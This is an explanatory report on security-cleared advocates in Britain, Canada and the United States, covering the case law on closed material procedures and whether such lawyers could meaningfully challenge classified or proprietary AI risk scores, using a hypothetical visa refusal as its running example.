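# Security-cleared advocates and the challenge to secret or proprietary AI decisions

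## Secret evidence, opaque AI decisions and the lawyers allowed to look

A cleared advocate is a lawyer with a security clearance, appointed by a government or court to read secret evidence and argue on the side of a person who may not read it. Britain and Canada call these lawyers special advocates. The United States has two near equivalents. The FISA Court, which authorises foreign-intelligence surveillance, hears from amici, who assist a court with argument or expertise and represent no party. Special attorneys can act in the Alien Terrorist Removal Court, which Congress set up in 1996 to deport alleged terrorists on classified evidence. That court received its first case only in 2026, and Vladeck's *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court's First Case* (2026) discusses it.

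Cleared advocates have so far dealt mostly with ordinary intelligence material. Governments now also use AI systems to grade visa applications and select benefit claims for investigation, and the people affected often cannot find out how a system reached its output. Whether a cleared advocate could test such an output depends partly on how well these lawyers have tested conventional secret evidence and partly on how AI outputs differ from it.

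### The right to see and answer the evidence

In a common-law trial, each party has a right to know the case against him and the evidence for it, to respond, to call witnesses and to cross-examine the other side's witnesses. Lord Dyson (2011) restated this rule in *Al Rawi and others v The Security Service and others*, when the UK Supreme Court considered a claim by men who accused Britain's intelligence services of complicity in their detention and ill-treatment abroad. He quoted a 1962 Privy Council decision, *Kanda v Government of Malaya*, under which an accused person must know of any evidence or statement that affects him and have a fair chance to correct or contradict it.

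Natural justice, which includes a party's right to know and answer the case against them, is separate from open justice, the principle that courts sit and give judgment in public. A court can exclude the public while both parties stay and keep all their rights, but excluding one of the parties is a much bigger step.

The rule serves accuracy as well as fairness to the person. The government's lawyers in *Al Rawi* argued that a judge who reads everything is more likely to reach the right result than one who reads only what both sides may see. Lord Kerr, who agreed with Dyson, thought this a fallacy, because the party that holds the secret material largely decides what to produce and how to present it. "Evidence which has been insulated from challenge may positively mislead," he wrote.

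Governments do have reasons to withhold evidence. Disclosure might expose an informant, damage relations with a foreign state or help criminals. In *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*, a High Court judgment about the treatment of a special advocate, Mr Justice Chamberlain (2026) accepted that some of the papers special advocates handle could put lives at risk if made public.

The secret in a case can be a single fact, such as whether the home secretary had served Apple with a "technical capability notice" under surveillance law. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) heard a dispute over that question as the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British body that hears complaints against the intelligence agencies. The home secretary argued that confirming or denying the notice would damage national security. Apple and the campaign groups on the other side replied that public information already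 made the answer plain. The tribunal held one part of the hearing in public, one without the campaign groups, and one without either them or Apple. In the last two parts, a lawyer appointed by the tribunal, known as counsel to the tribunal, argued in support of the excluded parties.

English courts have an older way of handling such material, called public interest immunity. A judge weighs the harm of disclosure against the needs of justice, and if the document stays secret, neither side may rely on it. This keeps the parties equal, but the court loses evidence, and occasionally it cannot try the case at all. In *Carnduff v Rock* (2001), a police informer sued for payment, and the Court of Appeal struck out the claim because a fair trial would have required examining information that the police had to keep confidential.

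In a closed material procedure, the court admits secret evidence but excludes the person whose case it is while that evidence is heard. The judge reads the closed material and may base the decision on it, while the excluded party sees only the open material and perhaps a gist, a summary that is safe to disclose. British judges would not extend this procedure to ordinary civil claims on their own authority, but Parliament did so in the Justice and Security Act 2013.

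The special advocate is there to reduce the unfairness. As Chamberlain describes the role, the government's Law Officers appoint the advocate, nearly always a lawyer whom the excluded party has chosen, to represent that party's interests without taking instructions. Once the advocate has seen the closed material, the two may communicate only with permission. Dyson pointed out that some litigants know nothing about the matters in the closed material and could not have helped anyway, but he thought the restriction put the advocate at a disadvantage in many other cases.

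### Three ways an AI output can be opaque

An opaque AI decision is a decision about a person based on the output of an AI system whose workings are classified, proprietary or too complex to understand. More than one of these can apply to the same system.

Classification is the form of AI secrecy closest to ordinary secret evidence. An agency may keep a system secret because people who understood it could evade it, or because its data came from secret sources. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, lists the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security among the American agencies that have begun to use AI in decisions and operations. The title of her Just Security essay, *The Double Black Box*, refers to an AI system that is opaque even to its users, operating inside a national-security apparatus that outsiders cannot see into.

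A company may withhold evidence to protect its own secrets even when the state has nothing to hide. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) gives the example of MiDAS, the software Michigan used in deciding unemployment claims. Claimants who sued asked for the system's decision trees and the authorship of each change to them. Three private contractors refused, arguing that the logic was a trade secret. The state agency also objected, citing the privacy of roughly 44,000 affected claimants.

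The remaining obstacle is complexity. *Around the Black Box* (Casale, 2021) uses the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, used to predict reoffending. The tool contains 4.2 million interdependent decision points, and an officer who has the output and some of the inputs cannot reconstruct why a suspect received a particular rating.

The usual division of the subject comes from the researcher Jenna Burrell, who separates deliberate secrecy, ordinary people's inability to read code, and the intrinsic difficulty of following a machine-learning system at full scale. Lord Sales, a serving Supreme Court judge, adopts much the same three categories in his lecture *AI and Public Law* (2025). For cleared advocates, however, it helps to separate state secrecy from company secrecy, since a different person controls access to each. The other two categories can be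 combined because both call for an expert. An expert can fully make up for a lawyer's inability to read code, but may only be able to explain part of how a large model works.

A security clearance is a government's permission for a named person to read certain state secrets. It gives access only to state secrets, and not always to all of them. Deeks noted on the Lawfare podcast that a Justice Department lawyer cleared for a case about nuclear secrets is not cleared for counter-terrorism work elsewhere.

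Security clearance gives a lawyer no right to see a company's confidential material. The lawyer needs a court order, typically a protective order or, in England, a confidentiality ring, which lets named people see the material under restrictions. Such orders are routine in patent and competition cases and are less drastic than closed material procedures. Dyson knew of no intellectual-property case in which the court had let one side rely at trial on evidence that the other could not see.

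Permission to inspect a complex model does not make it understandable. A barrister with the highest clearance, alone with a model's weights (the numbers that training sets, often billions of them), would learn nothing about why it had scored one person as dangerous. She would need an expert and probably the means to run the system. The expert would also need a clearance and a place on the company's list of permitted readers, so the three obstacles can make each other worse.

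### A visa refusal

In a hypothetical case, a traveller applies for a visa to visit a sister. A classified system built by a private contractor combines travel records with intelligence data and scores the traveller as high risk. An official reads the file, sees the score and refuses the visa. The refusal letter gives only security grounds. The traveller goes to court, the judge agrees to hear the evidence in closed session, and a security-cleared advocate represents the traveller's interests.

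Most of this invented case has a real background, but the classification is an addition. The Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that gave applications risk ratings, which, according to Sales, significantly affected the outcomes. Campaigners challenged the tool, arguing that it used nationality as a proxy for race, and the Home Office dropped it in August 2020.

The refusal could be wrong for several different reasons. The system might have attached another person's journeys to the traveller's name. It might rate everyone with a certain travel pattern too high, so that the score could mislead even if the traveller's own file is accurate. Or the score might be reasonable as a rough signal, and the official might have treated it as a verdict. Casale cites a 1999 experiment on this last risk, in which people who relied on a faulty automated aid were right 59% of the time, against 97% for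 people without one. A laboratory task differs from a visa decision, and the figure describes what happens when the aid is wrong, not how often it is wrong. Still, the experiment suggests that a human signature at the end of the process is weak evidence that a human checked the score.

Each fault calls for different evidence. A careful lawyer might notice that the file contains the wrong person's journeys. To find out that the system overrates a whole group, the advocate needs system-level evidence, which covers how the system performs across many cases, such as its error rates. Sales makes the related point that bias may be very hard to detect until a system has produced enough decisions for a pattern to emerge.

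### What counts as a meaningful test

A cleared advocate has meaningfully tested secret evidence if they receive the relevant material, can find errors in it, can present the judge with an alternative account, and can change what is disclosed or the result. An advocate who attends every hearing and argues well may still not meet all four conditions.

Advocates need more than the bundle that the government intends to rely on. In the visa case, the official's file might be ten pages long and the useful documents might all be elsewhere, for instance in the contractor's testing records. Advocates can also lose access they had taken for granted. In *Al-Libi*, Rachel Toney, a special advocate, used closed files from an earlier, similar case to argue for wider disclosure, and in December 2025 Chamberlain ruled in her favour on its scope. The following month, government staff, one of them from the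 team that represented the other side, removed those files from the safe in her chambers while she was out. The files went back under a court order in February. Chamberlain found no improper purpose in the intelligence service's request for them, but he sharply criticised how officials had carried it out.

Finding errors takes time and the right skill, which is a barrister's for a witness statement but at least partly a statistician's for a risk score.

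The ban on free communication does the most harm when the challenge depends on a rival account of the evidence. Suppose the traveller's score is high because of three trips to a border town, made to nurse a dying parent. The advocate sees the trips but doesn't know the reason for them, and the traveller, who could explain them, doesn't know they matter. A gist that mentioned the town would let the traveller supply the explanation, which is why arguments over disclosure can decide a case before anyone reaches the merits. Apart from this difficulty, Lord Kerr thought that any challenge a special advocate can present is ultimately only theoretical and abstract.

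The last requirement, the power to change the outcome, means that explanation alone cannot satisfy the test. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) studied 65 submissions on Australia's draft AI ethics principles. The submissions disagreed on what it means to contest an algorithmic decision, but treated it as a protection for individuals that needs the same processes as contesting a human decision. The paper argues that people need a way to challenge a decision and a process for reviewing it, as well as an explanation. Most of the submissions came from academics and companies, so they are weak evidence of what people harmed by these decisions want. An advocate can have the power to change the outcome and still lose, since a refusal will survive a thorough test if the traveller really is dangerous.

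### Where people disagree

Defenders of cleared advocates see them as a workable compromise. The UK government's *Closed material procedure* (2024), its reply to a statutory review by the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, argues that closed hearings let courts try claims that might otherwise collapse, and so give judges more power over the executive. Ouseley had found that the 2013 Act was meeting its objectives and that fears about its practical operation had mostly not come true, though he also made 20 recommendations. The government is the main user of the procedure, so its approval counts for less than his. Judges have been supportive too. One Court of Appeal judge wrote in 2010 that the system, "although inherently imperfect", enjoyed a high degree of confidence among those who regularly heard such cases. Those judges see both the open and the closed evidence, but excluded parties see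 only the open evidence, and in some of the early detention cases, as Chamberlain recalls, they refused to take part at all.

An article in Just Security makes the same argument about the United States. It accepts that the Alien Terrorist Removal Court raises due-process concerns but suggests that the court could still offer more legitimacy than current immigration proceedings.

Critics answer that the advocate's presence makes an unfair hearing look fair. The legal charity JUSTICE intervened in *Al Rawi* to argue that closed evidence is incompatible with the right to a fair and public hearing. After hearing from special advocates in 2007, a parliamentary committee found it hard to avoid the word "Kafkaesque". Some of the most persistent criticism comes from the advocates themselves. The Law Gazette reported that in 2024, 25 special advocates, including 16 King's Counsel, told the attorney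 general that they would accept no new appointments while defects in the system remained. This criticism is not quite a call for abolition. In *Secret Justice* (2021), a UK Human Rights Blog post introducing a collective submission by 33 special advocates, one of them accepted that secret evidence is inherently unfair to some degree and asked that the system not add to the unfairness.

A third view is that cleared advocates could be useful in challenging AI decisions, but only with technical access. Speaking about ordinary judicial review, Sales said that courts would need confidentiality rings, a greater willingness to admit expert evidence, and perhaps cross-examination of each side's experts, all of which would be slow and expensive. The need is hardly smaller when the claimant is excluded from the hearing. The main question is whether an expert who cannot trace a model's reasoning can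 still show that a particular score is unreliable, by running the system or studying its record.

Casale doubts that disclosure would achieve much with a machine-learning system. He would have the court ask instead whether the official could lawfully hand this decision to a machine, given how serious the decision is, what the system can do and how much responsibility the official keeps. A judge could answer that without inspecting the model. The traveller might win on that question and get a fresh decision, but still not know whether the score was wrong.

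## What the rules allow each kind of cleared advocate to do

How far a cleared advocate could help the refused traveller depends on the law that created the role. A special advocate in London can cross-examine the government's witnesses in a closed hearing, while an amicus at the FISA Court in Washington may address only issues the judges have chosen. Statutes and rules of court are evidence of what their drafters intended, but not of how often advocates use their powers or how well they succeed. The rules can still limit the help an advocate gives, since an advocate who must ask a judge before consulting a statistician may well go without one.

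### Starting a closed material procedure in Britain

The Justice and Security Act 2013 applies to civil cases in the High Court and the courts above it. The Ministry of Justice publishes the detailed rules for England and Wales as Part 82 of the Civil Procedure Rules. Sir Duncan Ouseley's review, the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), explains how they work.

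Suppose the traveller asks the High Court to overturn the visa refusal. The home secretary wants to rely on the classified score, so she applies for a declaration that allows closed material in the case. Other parties can also apply, and the court can act on its own initiative. The judge must be satisfied that the home secretary has considered claiming public interest immunity instead, and the home secretary must explain why she has not claimed it.

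The judge then applies two conditions. A party must hold relevant material that it would otherwise have to disclose and that would damage national security if disclosed, and the declaration must serve the "fair and effective administration of justice" in the case. These conditions are not hard to meet, since the material need not be central to the defence and the judge need not see all of it at this stage. Judges have rejected the argument that closed procedures are too unfair ever to meet the second condition, because accepting it would defeat the Act. They may still refuse a declaration when both conditions are met, but Ouseley found no case in which a judge had done so.

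However, the 2013 Act allows this procedure only on grounds of national security, whereas public interest immunity can also protect international relations, the economy and the fight against crime. A contractor's wish to protect its source code would therefore not be enough to bring the traveller's case into the procedure.

Once the home secretary decides to apply, she must immediately notify the attorney general, who can appoint a special advocate. The official notes to the *Justice and Security Act 2013* (2013) explain that Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own Law Officers for this. The government cannot rely on closed material at a contested hearing until a special advocate has taken up the role.

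At first, excluded parties could not choose their special advocates. The Law Officers appointed them while also serving as chief legal advisers to the ministers detaining the suspects, and some suspects did not trust the lawyers they were given. In 2005 a House of Commons committee recommended that excluded parties be allowed to choose from a list of cleared lawyers, and the government agreed, as Chamberlain recounts.

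The chosen advocate has to pass a "taint check", in which the party holding the secrets reviews the advocate's earlier closed cases for anything the advocate might let slip to the excluded party. Ouseley thought that the check need not be automatic, but the UK government insisted on it for every appointment, even a lawyer's first. The check could cause trouble when a system scores thousands of people, because an advocate who had already examined the software for another claimant would be the most useful person for the job but might fail the check for the same reason.

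### Contact before and after the closed material arrives

Until the government serves the closed material, the advocate can talk freely to the excluded party and to that party's ordinary lawyers, known as open representatives. This is their only chance to talk without restriction, and the excluded party has to guess what might matter. When the excluded party has a senior and a junior advocate, the government sometimes serves the papers on only one of them. The other can keep talking to the excluded party's side, but the two advocates cannot discuss the closed material with each other.

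After service, the advocate must not communicate with "any person about any matter connected with the proceedings", apart from the court, the government side and people who handle administration. The traveller may still write to the advocate through a solicitor, and the advocate may confirm receipt. In 2016 the rule, then headed *Special advocate*, required a direction from the court for any fuller reply. The current rule also allows a reply if the government agrees to it, which formalises an arrangement that lawyers on both sides had used since 2016.

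If the government does not agree, the advocate applies to the judge. The court sends the proposed message to the government, which may object to its content or form, and the judge decides, normally after a closed hearing. The government therefore usually reads the advocate's question before the traveller does, and may learn something about how the advocate plans to challenge its case.

As a partial exception, the government accepted in 2024 that some communications between advocates and excluded parties are confidential, and it promised to write the existing handling arrangements into a practice direction, a formal supplement to the rules. In October 2025 officials were still asking what the direction should contain, according to the minutes of the Civil Procedure Rule Committee (2025), the body that makes the rules.

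The words "any person" also cover experts. An advocate who wanted to ask a statistician whether the traveller's score was reliable would need the court's permission, and the government would see the proposed question and could object to it. Part 82 does not forbid expert help, but the rules provide no pool of cleared experts and no budget for them, so the advocate would have to arrange that help case by case.

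### The argument over disclosure

The government gives the closed material to the court and the advocate, with its reasons for withholding it. The advocate lists the passages that the excluded party could safely see. The government answers each request, and the two sides negotiate. They may agree to rephrase a sentence, black out a name or provide a gist. Sometimes they agree on a question to the excluded party that points towards an issue without revealing why it matters. In the traveller's case, a request to explain all journeys in a certain spring might bring out the story of the dying parent. The judge rules on any remaining disputes.

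If disclosure would damage national security, the judge must let the government withhold the material, however much it would help the excluded party. The judge must consider ordering a gist, but the gist cannot contain anything damaging either. The only limit on these rules is the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights, which the 2013 Act does not override. Courts have interpreted that right to require more disclosure in some kinds of case than in others.

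Even when the judge refuses permission to withhold a document, the government can keep it back. The judge can then stop the government from relying on the document or, if it would have helped the other side, make the government concede the point. The government told Ouseley that it had never withheld material after such a refusal.

All of this depends on the advocate having the right documents. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Special Immigration Appeals Commission* (2015), Leveson ruled on how much closed material ministers had to hand over in cases about exclusion from Britain and refused citizenship. According to *Counsel* magazine's summary, they had to give the advocates the material that the author of an official assessment had used to justify its facts or conclusions. If officials had later reanalysed the case, they had to supply enough material from the time of the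 decision to justify the result.

That test works well for an intelligence report, because the analyst who wrote it had read the sources. It is harder to apply to a risk score, because the official who refused the visa used the score and the file but probably never saw the system's error rates. On a narrow reading, the advocate would receive only what the official had. On a wider reading, the system made part of the assessment, so the advocate would receive its testing records too.

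The rules also make it hard to compare cases. In the *Al-Libi* judgment, Chamberlain held that an advocate may use closed documents from one case in another only with permission from the court or from the party that supplied them. Ordinary litigants face a similar restriction. But an advocate who noticed the same odd result in three visa files would have to ask the government or a judge before using them together.

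### The closed hearing and the two judgments

Since April 2026 the rules have expressly allowed an advocate to submit a position statement, a written case based on the closed material. The rule committee regarded this as codifying what advocates already did. The statement, which the excluded party never sees, can add new grounds or dispute further facts, but it cannot contradict that party's open case. If the traveller's solicitor has pleaded that the journeys were holidays, an advocate who finds evidence of a family illness in the closed file may be unable to argue that the illness was the reason for them.

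In the closed hearing, the special advocate can make arguments, call evidence and cross-examine witnesses. The open representatives do the same in the open hearing, where the special advocate has no right to call or question anyone. The judge may accept evidence that an ordinary court would exclude. After the parties finish exchanging documents before trial, the judge must review whether the case still needs closed material. Ouseley found that no review had led a judge to revoke a declaration.

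Many civil claims never reach a final hearing, and the advocate's role in them is limited. Ouseley recommended that special advocates be able to attend settlement talks and make private representations to the government. The government refused, arguing that such talks concern open matters and usually take place in buildings unsuitable for handling secret material. An advocate who had found a serious weakness in the closed evidence would therefore have no formal way to press it during mediation.

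At the end of the case, the judge gives an open judgment and, if the full reasons would reveal secrets, a separate closed one for the government and the advocate. The government has five days to object to anything in the draft open judgment. Advocates have no equivalent right to argue that closed passages belong in the open version, although judges consider such requests.

The excluded party can appeal but must decide whether to do so without knowing the closed reasons. Advocates often ask for permission to tell the party whether the closed part of the case offers good grounds for appeal, but judges do not routinely grant it.

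### The Special Advocates' Support Office

The excluded party's solicitor cannot prepare a special advocate's closed papers. The inquiry that gave excluded parties their choice of advocate also heard that advocates needed more support. In 2006 the government set up the Special Advocates' Support Office, whose staff prepare and file closed documents, carry them to and from the safes in advocates' chambers, and pass on requests to communicate. One group of staff handles these documents and another deals with the excluded party's lawyers.

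The office's staff work for the Government Legal Department, which also represents ministers in these cases, so they are in effect helping a lawyer to oppose their own colleagues. The office therefore keeps separate from the rest of the department so that an advocate's notes and plans do not reach the other side.

In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), a claimant argued that the procedure was unfair because the office shared premises and an employer with the government's lawyers. The Supreme Court disagreed. Lord Mance was satisfied that the office worked as a separate unit behind an internal barrier, and thought that any breach would come to light at once. The removal of Rachel Toney's files in January 2026 came to light only after a member of the opposing legal team had helped to collect them.

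The office also has a duty to keep the secrets safe. Chamberlain described the combination of duties as delicate, since the staff sometimes have to push back against the agencies that own the material. An office outside the legal department would remove the shared employer, but the agencies would still have to trust it with their papers.

### Canada's special advocates

Canada's Parliament created special advocates in 2008, a year after the Supreme Court rejected a system that gave the excluded party no such lawyer. They act mainly in security certificate cases, in which two ministers declare a non-citizen inadmissible and a Federal Court judge decides whether the certificate is reasonable.

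Under Canada's Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, the judge appoints the advocate from a list of eligible lawyers kept by the minister of justice. The judge must appoint the lawyer the excluded party requests unless this would cause unreasonable delay, create a conflict of interest or risk the accidental release of secrets the lawyer already knows. The last exception serves much the same purpose as Britain's taint check, but a judge makes the decision.

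The advocate can challenge the claim that disclosure would cause harm, as well as the relevance, reliability and weight of the secret evidence. The Act lets the advocate make submissions and cross-examine witnesses. The judge can authorise anything else necessary to protect the excluded party's interests, which could include the use of an expert. After reading the secret material, the advocate needs the judge's permission to talk to anyone about the case.

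The judge must ensure that the excluded party receives a summary that leaves them "reasonably informed" of the case, but may rely on evidence that the summary omits. Amendments in 2015 strengthened the government's position. The judge can now excuse the minister from giving the advocate some relevant material that the minister's case does not rely on, and the minister can appeal immediately against a disclosure order. Other appeals need a certificate from the judge that the case raises a serious question of general importance.

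### Amici in the FISA Court

The FISA Court usually hears only the government. When its appeal court first sat, in 2002, the solicitor general argued with no opposing lawyer present. Congress partly changed this in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, after Edward Snowden had disclosed two mass surveillance programmes that the court had approved. Chin's *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* recounts how Congress considered and rejected a permanent special advocate for the court. Congress settled for a panel of part-time, security-cleared outside lawyers.

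Under the 2015 Act, the court must appoint an amicus when it judges that an application involves a new or significant interpretation of the law, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. It may appoint one in any other case, including to supply technical expertise. An amicus can offer arguments that protect privacy, information about intelligence collection and communications technology, or anything else relevant. The Act does not require an amicus to oppose the government, so one who agrees with the government can say that to the judges.

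An amicus sees the application and other materials that the judges consider relevant, but cannot demand the underlying file. An amicus also cannot appeal, although the judges can choose to refer a legal question to their appeal court.

Ordinary applications to watch one person mostly fall outside the scheme. Chin gives the example of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Four judges in turn approved the FBI's surveillance of him without an amicus, and the Justice Department's inspector general later found serious factual errors and omissions in all four applications. Page had no chance to correct them, and the law did not require anyone to try for him.

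In 2024 Congress renewed Section 702, the government's main power to collect foreigners' communications from American companies. The renewal law told the court to appoint an amicus for its regular review of the programme, unless this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay, and to look for someone who knew both civil liberties and intelligence collection. But it also limited amici whom the court must appoint to the specific issues that the court identifies. An amicus who spots a different problem in the papers has no clear right to raise it.

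### Special attorneys in the removal court

A cleared lawyer can do less in the Alien Terrorist Removal Court than the title of the role suggests. In the 2011 edition of the United States Code, *Alien Terrorist Removal Procedures* (2011) normally requires the government to offer an unclassified summary of its secret evidence. The judge approves the summary only if it is good enough for the person facing removal to prepare a defence. If the government fails twice to produce an adequate summary, the hearing ends.

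The case goes on without a summary only if the judge finds that the person's continued presence and the summary itself would each probably cause serious and irreparable harm to national security, or death or serious injury. A permanent resident then gets a special attorney. Anyone else, such as a tourist or a student, gets only a notice that no summary is possible.

The special attorney reads the classified evidence and can challenge its truthfulness in a closed session. The Code does not expressly allow the attorney to call witnesses or consult an expert. A special attorney who reveals the classified information to the permanent resident, or to that person's other lawyers, faces between 10 and 25 years in prison. As written, this ban is narrower than the British one because it covers only the information, not every conversation about the case. But with a ten-year minimum sentence, few lawyers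 would risk asking a question that might count as disclosure, and the Code contains no procedure for checking with the judge first.

The appeal rights are unusually generous. If the permanent resident loses without having received a summary, the federal appeals court in Washington automatically reviews the case and looks at the facts afresh, unless the person waives the review. Only the special attorney may represent the person there on classified issues.

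It is unclear how the court will reconcile the roles of the special attorney and the defence lawyer, whom the Code also guarantees. The Code describes two lawyers and forbids one to share secrets with the other, whereas *Message from Chief Judge Joan N. Ericksen* describes a single publicly funded lawyer, with a clearance, for permanent residents.

### Lawyers who assist a tribunal

Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal uses counsel to the tribunal in place of a special advocate. According to Chamberlain, this lawyer acts at the tribunal's direction and not in the interest of any party. In practice the tribunal may direct counsel to argue the excluded party's side, as happened in the Apple case. Under its 2018 rules, the tribunal may also ask counsel to identify material that it could disclose, cross-examine witnesses and make sure that it hears all the relevant arguments. The tribunal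 can widen or narrow these tasks at its discretion, whereas a special advocate's powers come with the appointment. The parties can appeal on a point of law if they get permission, but counsel cannot.

The Data Protection Review Court in Washington has advocates called special advocates, but their job lies somewhere between the two British roles. President Biden ordered the court's creation in October 2022 to satisfy European law on sending personal data to the United States. People in approved countries can complain, through their own data protection authority, that American intelligence agencies have handled their data unlawfully. An official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates first, and a panel of three judges can then review the result.

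The attorney general appoints the judges and a small group of special advocates, and the panel selects one advocate for each case. The advocate argues for the complainant's interest but is not the complainant's lawyer, and must also keep the panel well informed on the issues and the law. The advocate communicates with the complainant through written questions, which a Justice Department office checks for secrets before sending them on. The complainant receives a standard reply saying that either the review found no violation or the court ordered a remedy, which neither confirms nor denies any surveillance. The complainant cannot appeal.

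Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the European Commission's 2023 decision that relies on this system. He argued, among other things, that the review court was not independent because the executive branch had created it. The General Court dismissed his case, *Latombe v Commission*, on 3 September 2025, citing the rules that protect the judges from removal without cause and forbid the attorney general and the agencies to interfere in their work.

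The ruling is weaker support for the special advocate than it may look, because the dispute was mainly about the judges' independence. The General Court also assessed the American rules as they stood in July 2023, so it did not decide whether later political changes had undermined them. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in October 2025.

### The roles compared

| Role | Who appoints | Whose interests | Contact after seeing the material | Power to call evidence | Expert help | Appeal |
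|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British special advocate (2013 Act) | Law Officers, nearly always following the excluded party's choice | Excluded party's | Only if the government agrees or the court permits | Yes, in closed hearings | No set provision; consulting an expert needs the court's permission | Excluded party may appeal; advocate can act in the closed part |
| Canadian special advocate | Judge, from the justice minister's list | Excluded party's | Only if the judge permits | Can cross-examine; calling evidence needs the judge's authority | Possible with the judge's authority | Needs a certificate from the judge, except for ministers resisting disclosure |
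| FISA Court amicus | The court | No party's; may argue for privacy | No client to contact | No express power | Court may appoint a technical amicus | None; court may refer a legal question upwards |
| Special attorney | Removal court judge, from a cleared panel | Permanent resident's | May not reveal classified information; 10 to 25 years in prison for doing so | Can challenge the evidence; no express power to call more | No provision | Automatic review; special attorney handles classified issues |
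| Counsel to the tribunal | Investigatory Powers Tribunal | No party's; tribunal may ask for arguments on the excluded party's side | As the tribunal directs | Can cross-examine if the tribunal asks | As the tribunal directs | None for counsel; parties need permission |
| Data Protection Review Court special advocate | Attorney general appoints the group; panel selects | Argues for the complainant's interest and informs the panel | Written questions, after a security check | Argues on the record; no express power to call witnesses | No set provision | None for the complainant |

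## What courts have ruled about fairness when a cleared advocate takes part

Parliament can let a lawyer question secret witnesses, but judges decide whether the hearing is fair. Over thirty years, their rulings have come to depend on whether the excluded party is told the gist of the secret case, because that party can often explain evidence that the advocate cannot. The courts have therefore had to decide how much the government must tell that party, and in which kinds of case it can put national security first and tell them almost nothing.

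### Chahal, Roberts and the early doubts

Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist living in Britain, spent more than six years in detention while the home secretary tried to deport him to India as a threat to national security. No British court could examine the evidence. An advisory panel read it, but the home secretary was free to ignore the panel's advice. Chahal saw only an outline of the allegations and had no lawyer before the panel.

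In *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that this was not the judicial review of detention that the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The judges accepted that governments might have to rely on confidential material, but thought a state could protect its sources and still give the person "a substantial measure of procedural justice". They cited Canada, where they understood that a security-cleared lawyer cross-examined the witnesses in the person's absence and the person received a summary of the evidence.

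Britain created special advocates the next year. The Strasbourg court had described the Canadian example slightly inaccurately, since Canada's cleared lawyers worked before a committee that reviewed the intelligence service, not in Federal Court hearings. More importantly, the court had recommended a technique without examining a case that used it. *Chahal* is therefore good authority that a cleared advocate can help, but it does little to establish that having one is enough to make a hearing fair.

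In *Roberts v Parole Board* (2005), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by three votes to two that the Parole Board could appoint a special advocate even though its rules did not mention them. Harry Roberts was serving a life sentence for the murder of three policemen in 1966. When the board considered his release, it withheld some evidence from him and his lawyers because disclosure would have put an informant at risk, and gave it to a special advocate instead. The board's rules allowed it to withhold material, and the majority held that its general power to do things incidental to its work allowed it to appoint an advocate to reduce the harm to Roberts.

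Lord Bingham dissented in *Roberts*. He thought that only Parliament could authorise such a procedure, and he compared a prisoner's attempt to answer undisclosed allegations to firing blind at a hidden target. The majority did not promise that the hearing would be fair. Lord Woolf, who was in the majority, wrote that an advocate was never a panacea. Bingham relied on that caution in the House of Lords' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v MB* (2007). As he understood it, none of his colleagues in *Roberts* had accepted that a hearing with severe consequences could be fair if the person did not know enough to challenge the case, "with or without a special advocate".

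### Canada's "substantial substitute"

The Supreme Court of Canada's first major case on the subject involved no cleared advocate. Ministers had certified Adil Charkaoui, a Moroccan-born permanent resident, as a security threat, and a Federal Court judge read the secret evidence with only the government's lawyers present. In *Charkaoui v Canada* (2007), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this violated the right to fundamental justice under Canada's constitution. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin accepted that the Federal Court judges were independent and conscientious. But they could not investigate for themselves, and no one at the hearing was responsible for finding what the government had missed.

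McLachlin wrote that the state must either give the person the necessary information or find "a substantial substitute" for it. She cited Britain's special advocates to show that Parliament had less harmful methods available, while noting the criticism that they could not talk freely to the excluded party. This defeated the government's argument that it needed the existing system, but did not settle whether special advocates would be a good enough substitute.

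In *Canada v Harkat* (2014), Mohamed Harkat, an Algerian refugee whom the government linked to Osama bin Laden's network, challenged the system that Parliament had created after *Charkaoui*. The Supreme Court upheld it, partly by interpreting the statute as imposing strict duties. The excluded party must receive an "incompressible minimum" of information, enough to instruct his own lawyers and give useful guidance to the special advocates. If the minister cannot provide this without harming national security, the minister must withdraw the evidence, even if the case then fails. The court also told judges to let advocates communicate with others about the case unless the government shows a real, not merely speculative, risk of harmful disclosure.

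Harkat's advocates also wanted to question the intelligence service's informants, but the court said that this should be a last resort. The majority refused to give those informants the near-absolute anonymity that police informants have, but Parliament gave them a version of it the following year. The advocates could therefore dispute what an informant had reported but could rarely question the informant.

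### How the gist became a requirement

In Britain, the dispute over fairness became acute in cases about control orders. A 2005 Act let the home secretary restrict a person's movements and daily life on reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism, and a judge then reviewed the order. The judge who reviewed the order against a man known as MB found that the case against him lay wholly in the closed material, so the open case was a bare assertion that he could only deny.

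In *MB* in 2007, five judges disagreed about whether a special advocate was enough to make a hearing fair. Lord Hoffmann thought it always was, because otherwise the home secretary would have to choose between exposing secrets and abandoning an order that she believed necessary. Lord Bingham thought that MB had not had a fair hearing. The other three thought that the trial judge should decide case by case. Lord Brown added that a hearing might be fair without disclosure if the judge was sure that no challenge could have succeeded.

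Trial judges then read the decision differently. One concluded that the excluded party must always know the gist of the case against them, and another that there was no fixed minimum of disclosure. A majority of the Court of Appeal took the second view. Lord Justice Sedley, dissenting, wrote that it was "seductively easy" to think a case unanswerable after hearing only one side. He said most barristers had seen apparently solid evidence fall apart after ten minutes of well-informed cross-examination.

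In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a complaint by 11 men whom the government had held without trial as suspected terrorists after the attacks of September 2001. All the judges agreed that a special advocate could do valuable work by testing evidence and arguing for more disclosure. But the court said the advocate could not do this "in any useful way" unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give effective instructions.

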